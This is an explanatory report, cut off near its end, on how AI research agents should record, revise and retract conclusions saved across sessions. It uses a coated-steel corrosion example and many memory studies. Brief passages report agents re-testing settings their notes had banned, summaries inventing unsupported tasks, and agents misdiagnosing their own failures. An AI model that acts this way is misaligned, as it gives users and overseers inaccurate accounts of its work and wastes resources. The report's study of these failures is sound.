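# How AI research assistants should record, revise and retract their own earlier conclusions

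## How a research agent comes to rely on its own old conclusions

A research agent is a language model that carries out an investigation by itself, using tools such as search, code and laboratory instruments. These investigations can now last for days or weeks. No model can process that much work at once, so the agent saves notes as it goes and later works from them. Some notes turn out to be wrong, and others become outdated. Human scientists have the same problem and deal with it through errata, retractions and emails. An agent is worse off because it keeps none of its earlier reasoning except what it saved.

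### Why the work comes in sessions

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the text it is given and chooses an action, such as running a program or fetching a paper. The result becomes part of that text, and the model chooses again.

Such loops can go on for weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had done more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research, assembling data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week campaign at Amazon with more than 220 experiments on a book recommendation system.

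An agent's context window limits how much text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is enough for several long novels, but according to *CytoCoScientist* (2026), which describes an agent for biological research, the full state of a project outgrows the window over time. A bigger window helps only up to a point, because models recall the contents less accurately as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot.

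Developers therefore split the work into sessions. A session is one continuous run of the agent, after which it keeps only what it saved. According to an Anthropic blog post quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In *Épi*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent for mathematical research whose investigations can span many sessions. Its experiments keep running from one session to the next. Each new session starts from a handover note on the current state and next steps, plus any saved lessons that look relevant.

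Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a feature that lets Claude keep files between conversations. When the feature is on, Claude receives a standing instruction to assume it may be interrupted, because a reset can come at any moment and erase any progress Claude has not saved to a file.

### What survives from one session to the next

The simplest thing to carry over from one session to the next is a progress file. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude spend several days writing a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude kept a running file, which Mishra-Sharma compares to lab notes, with the current status, finished tasks, accuracy at checkpoints, known limitations and failed approaches. The file needs to include the failed approaches and why they failed, because otherwise Claude will try the same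 approaches again in a later session.

Larger systems use a memory store, which consists of notes, files or a database that later sessions read. The store that Huang and colleagues built for Épi holds reusable lessons and dead ends, while code and detailed notes are kept in ordinary files that the agent opens when it needs them. When a conversation nears the context window's limit, the model can also summarise it and continue from the summary in a new window. This is called compaction, and it may lose details that seemed minor at the time.

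Researchers sort all this with terms from psychology. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, distinguishes four kinds of memory:

- Working memory is whatever sits in the context window now.
- Episodic memory consists of records of particular events, such as one tool call or one observation.
- Semantic memory holds general knowledge that the agent has abstracted from events.
- Procedural memory holds reusable skills, often as code that the agent can run.

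*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about building designs, also divides memory by how long it lasts. Short-term memory is the history of one session, and long-term memory persists across sessions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates internal memory, which is in the model's weights and running state, from external memory, which is outside the model. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stayed fixed in Épi's campaigns. An agent with fixed weights needs external memory to use in its tenth session what it learned in its first.

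### Records and conclusions

In Du's example of how semantic memory arises, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent turns the three events into a general note that this user prefers to put the day first. The three corrections are source records, meaning saved observations, measurements or documents. The note is a conclusion, meaning a claim that the agent inferred from source records or other conclusions and saved for later use. The items a conclusion is based on are its support.

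A conclusion depends on the evidence behind it, so new evidence can overturn it even though the note recording it hasn't changed. A source record can also mislead, since instruments drift and documents contain errors, but nothing that happens later changes what a gauge showed on a given day.

In practice, records and conclusions are often kept side by side. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that share a log of every completed experiment and keep hypothesis documents and registries of dead ends alongside it. An entry in a dead-end registry is a conclusion, though it looks like a record. In the Amazon campaign, for example, a human researcher maintained a file of findings for one of the agents. The file warned that training for 100 epochs (100 passes through the data) causes overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. The poor results of the earlier runs are records,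 but the ban is an inference from them, regardless of who wrote it, and might no longer hold if the dataset grew tenfold.

Some systems also save dependency links, each of which points from a conclusion to one item of its support. *CytoCoScientist* stores these links for its hypotheses, programs and manuscripts. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an agent for data analysis and literature search in which every statement in the final report cites either a publication or an analysis notebook.

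Saving conclusions is worthwhile because re-deriving them (working them out again from their current support) takes a lot of time and computation. In the more compute-intensive of the two Amazon systems, a single iteration took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. Chandran and colleagues estimate that this system lost about five iterations, or up to four days of machine time, to settings that its notes already listed as failures. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which an agent completed over 80% of the tasks with active memory but only about 45% with just a long context.

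An agent's records need maintenance because what it writes down affects what it does next, which in turn affects what it writes down. As Du points out, one bad entry can contaminate many later steps. Errors could spread in a similar way in Mishra-Sharma's cosmology program, where a small numerical error in the treatment of the early universe could subtly shift every result computed after it.

An entry that was correct when written can become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case in which human engineers drew the conclusion. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so they built context resets into the surrounding software. When they ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, the finding no longer held.

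Trusting notes less can also go badly, as it did for the Amazon agents. One of them tried the forbidden 100 epochs at least six times, and it failed each time. The agents tended to justify such re-tests by saying that the context had changed. Sometimes it has, and then re-testing is right. But an agent that reopens every question gets no benefit from its notes, so it needs a way to tell which old conclusions are worth revisiting.

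*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 research runs, produced by eight pairings of model and software on 100 tasks. It traces the agents' cognitive failures to a shared inability to check what they produced against what they found, and to act when the findings don't support it. Newer models may do better. Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the model as "more willing to question inherited conclusions" but gives no figure for the improvement.

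This report describes old conclusions as stale, superseded or retracted. A conclusion is stale if it is no longer correct but the store still presents it as current. It is superseded if a newer conclusion has replaced it. It is retracted if the agent has withdrawn it without a replacement, so that the question is open again. An agent supersedes or retracts a conclusion on purpose, but staleness can go unnoticed for weeks. *Operative Contexts*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls the unnoticed case "silent contextual misalignment". The agent acts on information that does not fit the situation, perhaps a verdict that was once accurate but is now out of date, and the user cannot see this happening.

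### The coated steel

An invented case makes the problem concrete. A client asks a research agent whether a coating protects steel from corrosion, and will accept the coating only if it cuts metal loss by at least 22%. The agent exposes bare and coated samples and measures the metal loss with a gauge. The mean readings are 45 micrometres for bare steel and 35 for coated steel. In the project files the agent finds calibration note A, according to which the gauge reads 5 micrometres too high. It subtracts 5 from each reading, gets 40 and 30, and saves three conclusions:

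- C1: the coating cuts metal loss by 25%.
- C2: coated samples lose less metal than bare ones.
- C3: the coating meets the client's 22% threshold.

C1 and C2 both depend on the two readings and note A, because the agent drew them from the same corrected values. C3 depends on C1 and the client's threshold. The agent then writes report R, which recommends the coating, and sends it to the client.

Weeks later, in another session, the agent learns that note A is unreliable. It has the gauge recalibrated, and the gauge turns out to read 5 micrometres too low. The true losses are 50 and 40.

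| | Bare steel (micrometres) | Coated steel (micrometres) | Difference (micrometres) | Cut in metal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 45 | 35 | 10 | 22.2% |
| Corrected by note A (gauge 5 too high) | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| After recalibration (gauge 5 too low) | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

A gauge error affects the three conclusions differently. If the gauge reads too high by *e* micrometres (with *e* negative if it reads too low), the true losses are 45 − *e* and 35 − *e*. The difference is 10 whatever *e* is, so C2 survives any error that affects both sets of samples equally. The proportional cut is 10/(45 − *e*), which drops below 22% if the gauge reads too low by more than about 0.45 micrometres, and C3 then fails.

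After note A is discredited but before anyone has recalibrated the gauge, the agent might make the mistake of dropping the correction and going back to the raw readings. These give a cut of 22.2%, which makes the coating seem to barely pass. But losing confidence in a correction is not evidence that the gauge was accurate. The agent does not yet know *e*, so it has no figure for C1 and no grounds for C3, and it should withdraw both until the recalibration is done. It can keep C2 throughout.

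By the end, a good agent has changed C1 from 25% to 20%, kept C2, reversed C3 (the coating does not meet the threshold), corrected R and told the client. An agent could fail by correcting the number in C1 but leaving the recommendation unchanged. It could also over-retract by discarding every conclusion that drew on note A, including C2, which the remaining support still justifies.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a similar case in a real laboratory, where agents tested theoretical predictions about quantum spins in diamond. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and changed the measurement protocol without relaxing their criteria for success. The revised experiment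 then supported the predictions. These agents caught the fault while they were still working on the experiment, whereas in the steel study it surfaces weeks later, after the agent has saved three conclusions and the client has read the report.

To handle that harder case, an agent has to do the following, roughly in this order, and its developers have to test whether it does:

1. Write each conclusion down together with its support, so that a later session can get from C1 back to the readings and note A.
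2. Preserve that evidence when it condenses its notes.
3. Notice that an earlier conclusion may be wrong.
4. Weigh the new evidence, here the recalibration, against the old conclusion.
5. Decide separately for C1, C2 and C3 whether to keep, change or withdraw each.
6. Mark the old versions so that no later session uses them as current.
7. Carry the change through to everything built on them, including R.
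8. Tell the client.

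## What to write down when a conclusion is reached

The agent in the steel study could save C1 as a single line in its notes: "The coating cuts metal loss by 25%." Weeks later, the agent learns that note A is unreliable. The line doesn't connect the 25% to note A, or even to a gauge, so in a new session the agent has no reason to doubt it.

Human laboratories have a similar problem, because people leave and others take over their projects. *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025), which covers in-house scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls for records that would let another person reconstruct the research. A new session of an agent is in that person's position. The records should show who did what, when, why and how, along with the materials, findings, interpretation and next steps. NIH also counts procedures for calibrating instruments as research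 records, so note A would deserve the same care as the readings.

### A full record for C1

In the record below, M1 and M2 are the saved gauge readings.

| Field | Entry for C1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The coating cuts metal loss by 25% |
| Scope | The samples in this study, under its exposure conditions; no evidence on other steels or longer exposure |
| Status | Current |
| Confidence | Moderate: the readings are on file, but nobody has checked note A |
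| Evidence | M1 (bare steel, mean reading 45 micrometres); M2 (coated steel, mean reading 35 micrometres); note A (gauge reads 5 micrometres too high) |
| Derivation | 45 − 5 = 40; 35 − 5 = 30; (40 − 30)/40 = 25% |
| Exact versions | M1, version 1; M2, version 1; note A, version 1 |
| What would overturn it | A calibration that finds any gauge error other than 5 micrometres too high; if the gauge reads *e* too high, the cut is 10/(45 − *e*) |
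| Date and author | 12 May 2026, session 3, research agent (with the name and version of its model) |
| Failed or rejected approaches | Raw readings without correction, which give 22.2%; rejected because of note A |

C2 and C3 each get their own record. The record for C3 points to C1, so an agent that starts from C3 can reach note A in two steps.

### What the fields are for

The claim should be precise enough for evidence to count against it. "The coating works" is too vague for that. Recording the scope limits how broadly a later session can apply the claim. In Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project, Claude for a while tested its program at only one set of physical parameters. A note that the program matched the reference code would have been right for that set but a guess for any other.

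The status field shows whether a later session may rely on the claim. C1 starts as "current" and gets a different status if the agent supersedes or retracts it.

A confidence level should be recorded with the reason for it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks agents that record probabilities while they research a forecast. On 229 questions, one agent's mean Brier score (a measure of forecasting error) fell from 0.200 at the first recorded forecast to 0.160 at the last, but it hardly changed over the final quarter of the research. The paper concludes that confidence alone is not enough to measure progress. In C1, the remark that nobody has checked note A is more useful than a figure such as 0.8 alone, because the next session can act on the remark.

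The evidence field holds the dependency links. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the research paper with a folder of files for agents. Each claim in the folder points to an experiment, and each experiment points to its raw output. Agents that worked from these folders answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents with the ordinary paper and code. They also reproduced more of the results (64.4% compared with 57.4%). The folders contain much else that a paper lacks, so these gains can't all be attributed to the pointers.

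Exact versions matter because people edit files. If someone corrects note A in place, a link to "note A" will take the agent to text that no longer supports C1. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built for this problem, with a field for the exact versions behind each verdict. The agent should also record exact software versions and settings. Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, made up about a quarter of the gaps.

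The agent should write down what would overturn a conclusion while it is still aware of the weak points. For C1, that is when it subtracts 5 because of a note it found in a folder. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its agents test a proposed memory before they save it, partly with probes meant to prove it wrong. Without those probes, the share of harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Writing a test down is weaker than running it, but sometimes nobody can run the test until a later session.

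The date shows which of the conflicting records is newest, and the author's identity helps a reader judge them. Liu and colleagues tag each event in a project with its origin, such as whether it came from the user or was suggested by the AI. An agent should also record its model version, since a finding about one model may not hold for the next, as Anthropic's engineers found with their context resets.

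### Failed approaches

Anthropic's guidance for scientific work that lasts several days particularly emphasizes recording failures. In the March 2026 post, Mishra-Sharma recommends a progress file named CHANGELOG.md and gives a sample entry about a failure. Claude had tried a numerical solver called Tsit5, found the equations too stiff for it (the solver would have needed impractically small steps), and switched to another solver, Kvaerno5. The entry gives the attempt, the reason it failed and the replacement in two short sentences. The reason is the most reusable part, because stiffness is also a problem for other solvers of the same type.

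Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (February 2026) calls failed approaches "the most important" item in the file. It also recommends standing instructions for the agent to read the file's current status and next steps at the start of every session, before writing any code, and to update the file continuously.

The stress on failures makes sense because they are expensive. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Recorded failures also help a reader judge the successes. *XScientist* (2026) describes a record format for long research projects, which keeps bugs and discarded branches for this reason. An agent that sees only the final successful experiment cannot know whether someone changed the metric midway or silently dropped a failed baseline.

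Recording that something failed is not enough if the agent gets the reason wrong. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on long visual puzzles in which a bad move can make a level impossible to finish. After a failure, the agents tried again with various kinds of memory. They usually opened with a different move, yet 79% of retries ended in the same dead end. Agents with the full history reached that dead end at least as often as agents without it. In all 24 of their summaries, the agents blamed clumsy execution or missing observations, such as a click that did not register, rather than the real cause, which was that the free holes had run out. In 15 of the summaries, they gave instructions to resume the failed attempt.

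Even a good failure note can limit what an agent tries. On five open-ended RE-Bench tasks, Liu and colleagues found that notes on earlier failures sped agents up but could also keep a capable agent from departing from the approach of previous runs. Stating the reason reduces this risk, because a reason can stop applying. In C1's record, the agent rejected the raw readings because of note A. Once note A is retracted, that reason no longer holds, and the agent has to think about the gauge again.

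### Corrections in a laboratory notebook

Laboratories have strict rules for correcting records. Under the University of California, San Francisco's 2021 guidance for electronic and paper lab notebooks, researchers should draw a single line through an error, write the correct information next to it, and date and initial the correction. They should never use white-out, and "bad data", outliers and failed experiments stay in the notebook. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* (1999) adds that a brief note in the margin should give the reason for striking something out. It warns that other ways of correcting can make the work illegible or invite the accusation that someone altered it afterwards.

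The electronic equivalent is a store that accepts new entries but no edits. The institute's current guide, also titled *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records*, recommends software that prevents changes to the original document, time-stamps entries and automatically attaches the author's identity. An ordinary notes file does none of this. NIH similarly warns that a researcher who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet a day or two later may have no clear way to validate the correction. Agents can partly address this by using Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Mishra-Sharma advises having the agent save to it after every meaningful unit of work.

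Some notebook rules don't carry over to AI agents because they exist to defend patents, such as the 1999 guide's rule that a witness sign each page. Guidelines also differ on what belongs in the notebook. UCSF asks for "facts, not opinions", while the National Cancer Institute encourages researchers to record even wild speculation. An agent can safely record both facts and speculation as long as it keeps source records separate from conclusions.

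### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

The most complete attempt to give an agent such a notebook comes from Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP) is software that stores an agent's hypotheses and enforces rules about how they change. It works like this:

1. The agent registers a hypothesis under a research question. The software gives it a permanent ID and stores the statement, an observation that it predicts, any parent hypotheses, and the agent's initial belief. The belief is a probability, and the agent has to give a reason for it.
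2. The agent tests the hypothesis with its ordinary tools, such as simulations.
3. It attaches the result as evidence, labels it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability with a reason.
4. The software decides whether the belief may move. For computations and analyses, the agent must certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Without this, the evidence stays on record, but the belief does not change.
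5. The agent requests a verdict. The software accepts "supported" only if the belief is 0.8 or above and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further as "dormant", with a reason.
6. The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, provided that each parent has a verdict or at least some evidence.

Each step adds an event to the hypothesis's log, and the software never overwrites or deletes events. It calculates the current belief and status by replaying the log from the start. In one example, belief in a hypothesis starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.16 after a piece of evidence, and the hypothesis ends as refuted. Anyone reading the log can see when and why the belief changed.

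Takahara and Mizoguchi tried HEP on three questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces prefers, and why. They also compared it with a planning agent that had the same goal, language model (GPT-5.5) and computational tools, with three runs of each. Of the planner's steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. In the HEP runs, a belief update came straight after evidence 78% of the time.

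Part of that contrast comes from the design. The HEP agent had a tool for updating beliefs, and every use that moved a belief counted as an update. For the planner, a language model had to find updates in free text. The comparison also covers only how the agents worked, and does not show whether HEP leads to more accurate answers.

Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge another weakness themselves. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Perhaps the agent gave high initial beliefs only to hypotheses that deserved them, or perhaps it did not test them hard enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for "supported", so many of them needed little or no increase in belief to meet it.

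The check in step 4 also relies on the agent's own judgement. It would probably not have stopped C1, because the agent had a calibration note and no reason yet to distrust it. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest automatic checks where possible, or having a separate agent do the audit. HEP would still have helped in the steel study by preserving the link from C1 to note A.

### Free text or structured fields

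Plain notes can be enough for a large project. Harvard Physics' *Links*, a page of examples of research with AI agents, includes a particle physics calculation that Matt Schwartz ran with Claude over 102 tasks and 270 sessions. The project kept its state in a tree of ordinary text files and led to a paper. Free text is quick to write and has room for doubts that a template has no field for.

Software can't do much with it, though. HEP can reject a premature verdict only because belief and status are separate fields. Some evidence suggests that structure also helps the agent itself. *When Should Agents Remember?* reports that removing structured hypotheses from its system hurt performance more than removing any other part. The success rate fell by 4.2 points on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, and the average score fell by 5.9 points on AppWorld, a test of tasks in everyday apps. The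 structured hypotheses also tied each lesson to a scope and a way of checking it, so the layout alone may not explain the drop.

Turning text into structured fields can lose information. In a test in Singh's *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system could answer questions about all of 30 facts when it received them in perfect form, but only 97% when a model had to extract the fields. Weaker models may also fail to maintain the records. Takahara and Mizoguchi found that HEP runs with GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of hypotheses unresolved. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

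It seems best to combine fields and free text in one record. Status, evidence, versions, date and author should be fields, because software has to search and compare them. The reasons for confidence and the lessons from failures can be short free text.

### One conclusion or several

C1 records only one answer, but an agent could instead save several candidates, each with a probability. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Belief Memory* with the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If the agent saves "the service has failed", it stops trying and never gets the evidence that the service was only limiting its traffic.

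Their system, BeliefMem, keeps both explanations. Each has a number *p*, and new supporting evidence of strength *d* raises it to

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*),

with a ceiling of 0.99. Evidence for a rival explanation cuts the number to 0.25. A language model estimates *d*, and the numbers for rival explanations need not add up to 1. Liao and colleagues stress that these are confidence scores and not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that such conclusions are right 80% of the time.

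They tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and on LoCoMo, a common benchmark of questions about long conversations. They then removed parts of it:

| Version of BeliefMem | ALFWorld tasks solved | LoCoMo score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates, with numbers | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates, numbers hidden from the agent | 51.8% | 28.5 |
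| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |

Most of the benefit came from keeping the alternatives in view on ALFWorld, and from the numbers on LoCoMo. But the single-conclusion version seems unusually weak for its kind. Mem0, an existing system that also commits to single conclusions, scored 35.2 on LoCoMo when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 according to its developers. BeliefMem's lead over the second figure is small.

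Singh got a less favourable result with Nous, a memory system that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. On 385 LoCoMo questions, Singh replaced the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the newest value. The word-overlap score fell only from 36.8 to 36.3, and a language model acting as judge slightly preferred the simpler rule. Singh's explanation is that LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory evidence from sources of different reliability, so tracking probabilities has little opportunity to help.

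Singh then wrote 60 scenarios that do contain such evidence and had Nous estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. In the four realistic types of scenario, Nous answered every question correctly. Keeping the newest value scored 67%, and a language model that read all the statements scored 90%. In a fifth type, where the false statements were worded confidently and the true ones hesitantly, Nous answered every question incorrectly. The perfect score therefore depends on confident statements usually being true, which Singh built into the realistic scenarios. A research agent should judge reliability by where evidence came from, since note A may well be worded confidently.

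An agent that saves probabilities should calculate them where it can instead of guessing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned first, they came close to the exact answer over ten pieces of evidence, and with code they could also handle problems that have no exact formula.

Recording several candidate answers is worthwhile when the evidence conflicts or when acting on one answer would stop the agent from testing the others, as with the online service. C1 needs only one answer, because the formula in its record already gives the cut for any gauge error. Adding probabilities to C1 could even mislead. Suppose the agent had used BeliefMem's rule, starting C1 at 0.7, and then taken five more sets of readings with the same gauge, each counting as evidence of strength 0.5. The probability would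 have risen to the 0.99 ceiling, because the rule counts each set as new support even though all of them share the same gauge error.

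## Summarising notes without losing the evidence

The full record for C1 has ten fields, and a project that runs for weeks may produce hundreds of conclusions on top of its readings, logs and failed runs. An agent can't reread all of that in every session, so it condenses its notes and may throw away what a later session needs to correct them.

### Why agents condense

Agents condense their running conversation (compaction). They also condense the memory store by rewriting many detailed records into a shorter summary or lesson (consolidation).

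According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent software usually compacts its context well before the window is full, to stay ahead of context rot. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that this removes 90–99% of the tokens. The model selects what to keep, and its selection may differ between runs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes.

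### What "25%" leaves out

Suppose the agent in the steel study condenses C1's record to "coating cuts corrosion 25%" and deletes everything else, including the readings. Later it learns that note A is unreliable. Even if it guesses that the 25% came from note A, it can't correct the figure without the readings.

The recalibration shows that the corrected losses were all 10 micrometres too small. Call the corrected loss for bare steel *b*. The corrected loss for coated steel was then 0.75*b*, and the true cut is

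0.25*b*/(*b* + 10).

In the study, *b* was 40, so the true cut is 20% and the coating fails the client's 22% threshold. If *b* had been 100, the true cut would have been 22.7% and the coating would have passed. The summary fits both cases. The agent can't even be sure of C2, because the summary doesn't show that the same gauge measured both sets of samples. It has to withdraw all three conclusions and measure again.

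*KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so a later question that depends on the difference between them can't be answered from the summary. To avoid this, the agent would have to know in advance what it will be asked in later sessions.

### Lost limits, sources and doubts

The one-line summary also omits that C1 covered only the samples in the study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made the claims broader in 26–73% of cases, for example by turning a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general. Telling models to be accurate made broad claims more likely. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the Claude models of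 the time did much better.

Summaries can also obscure who made a claim. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave models pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a less authoritative source, such as a third-party report. They tried 49 combinations of model and memory-writing prompt. In 48 of them, some summaries gave the weaker source's claim more authority than it deserved. When the prompt required the model to keep the claim, this happened 55.8% of the time. When the prompt also asked for the source and the degree of certainty, the rate fell to 9.9%. A summary of the steel study could make the same mistake by stating that the gauge reads 5 micrometres too high, when the agent has only read this in a note in a folder.

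Doubts can disappear over several rewrites. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) followed a Gemma model's notes through four rounds of rewriting. The share of notes with altered timing rose from 8.4% to 69.7%, and the share that changed whether something was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The set of notes also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

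A summary can also add things that the original record doesn't support. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 35 failed runs of an agent that used simulated everyday apps. In 29 of them, the agent went wrong by acting on a specific line of a summary, and 22 of those lines had no basis in anything the apps had returned. One user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summary listed a task that amounted to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

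Min and Chen then deleted summary lines that had no source, which raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%. But their check accepts the previous summary as a source, so an error in one summary can pass into the next.

### What repeated rewriting does to good notes

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this problem. Much of the study uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A model writes lessons from solved puzzles and is shown those lessons when it tries more puzzles.

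In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without any memory. It either wrote the lessons from all 19 at once (one-pass) or revised them after every puzzle (streamed). After ten rounds, it still solved at least 18 of the 19 with the one-pass lessons, but only 10 with the streamed ones.

Over ten repetitions, one-pass lessons still did better than streamed ones, averaging 70.0% compared with 55.8%, but they did not stay near 100%. Some of that fall is to be expected, since the puzzles were chosen because they had been solved.

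Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. It averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the puzzles in every run. The puzzles were the same after the first round and the tenth, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the drop between them.

One might expect newer models to do better if they could manage their own notes. The researchers let four of them run a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its memory freely, and tested each on 50 puzzles:

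| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended up doing better than it did with no memory, while GPT-5.5 gained only one puzzle at its peak and then lost six. Stronger models have come out since.

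The length of the notes does not seem to be the cause. Padding prompts to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles reduced accuracy by less than four points.

Another experiment compared forced and optional consolidation. Some agents had to turn every batch of puzzles into lessons and could not keep the originals. Others could keep raw episodes (puzzles with their solutions), delete them or consolidate them. The agents with a choice mostly kept the raw episodes and generally solved more puzzles over 400 steps than those forced to consolidate. Agents that could not consolidate at all did about as well as those with a choice.

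Making consolidation optional did not always help, though. Across ten runs, optional consolidation scored higher than forced consolidation when puzzles arrived one at a time (49.0% to 43.2%) but lower when they came in batches of eight (39.8% to 47.8%). The benefit of raw episodes was much clearer. GPT-5.4 averaged 76.6% with raw puzzles and solutions in view, compared with 38.6% without memory.

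### How lessons go wrong

One of the three mechanisms Zhang and colleagues identify is that models merge experiences that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles of six kinds and ended up with a single lesson, a recipe for objects inside a frame. It then attempted a puzzle that only required deleting everything of one colour. It got all ten test grids wrong with the lesson and all ten right without it.

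Rewriting also strips out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, lessons about moving objects misled an agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Rewriting can easily drop exceptions too.

The third is overfitting. When an agent sees only similar puzzles, its lessons become too specific to them. Accuracy held up on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

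The researchers also tested which part of the updating does the damage, with puzzles arriving one at a time:

| What the model could do when updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes, with no lessons | 76.6% |

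Deleting lessons was less harmful than editing them. Hiding the earlier lessons helped a lot, which suggests that old mistakes shape new lessons even when the model doesn't change the old text. But hiding them did not help with batches of eight, and the model wrote so many duplicates that they eventually overflowed the context window.

### A correction that fixed only half the note

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that remained after an update, in an agent that rewrites a short memory after every action. According to the memory at one point, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot held an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The updated memory had the right room but still listed the substance in the pot.

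The false claim about the pot stayed in the agent's memory through several more observations of an empty pot. It then became vague and dropped out without being corrected. The location also became wrong again. This episode shows that an agent can correct one line of its memory without checking the lines around it. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because Choi and colleagues picked the episode after the fact and their agents use small models.

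### The case for summaries

An agent can't keep everything in view. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that raw logs grow with every interaction, gather noise and may contain private information that the agent picked up by accident. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that raw histories can't be the long-term answer, because they grow without limit and are hard to apply to new kinds of problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that general principles survive repeated updates better than individual cases do, although it comes from systems that store experience in the model's weights.

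Summaries sometimes also lead to higher accuracy than raw logs. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with lessons from a method called ACE, and at most 70% with any selection of raw logs. In most of the study's other comparisons, some version of the raw logs did better.

Relying only on one's own summary is riskier than working from the full conversation. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about changed facts fell from 92% with the full conversation to 77% with short notes that it maintained itself.

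### Keeping both

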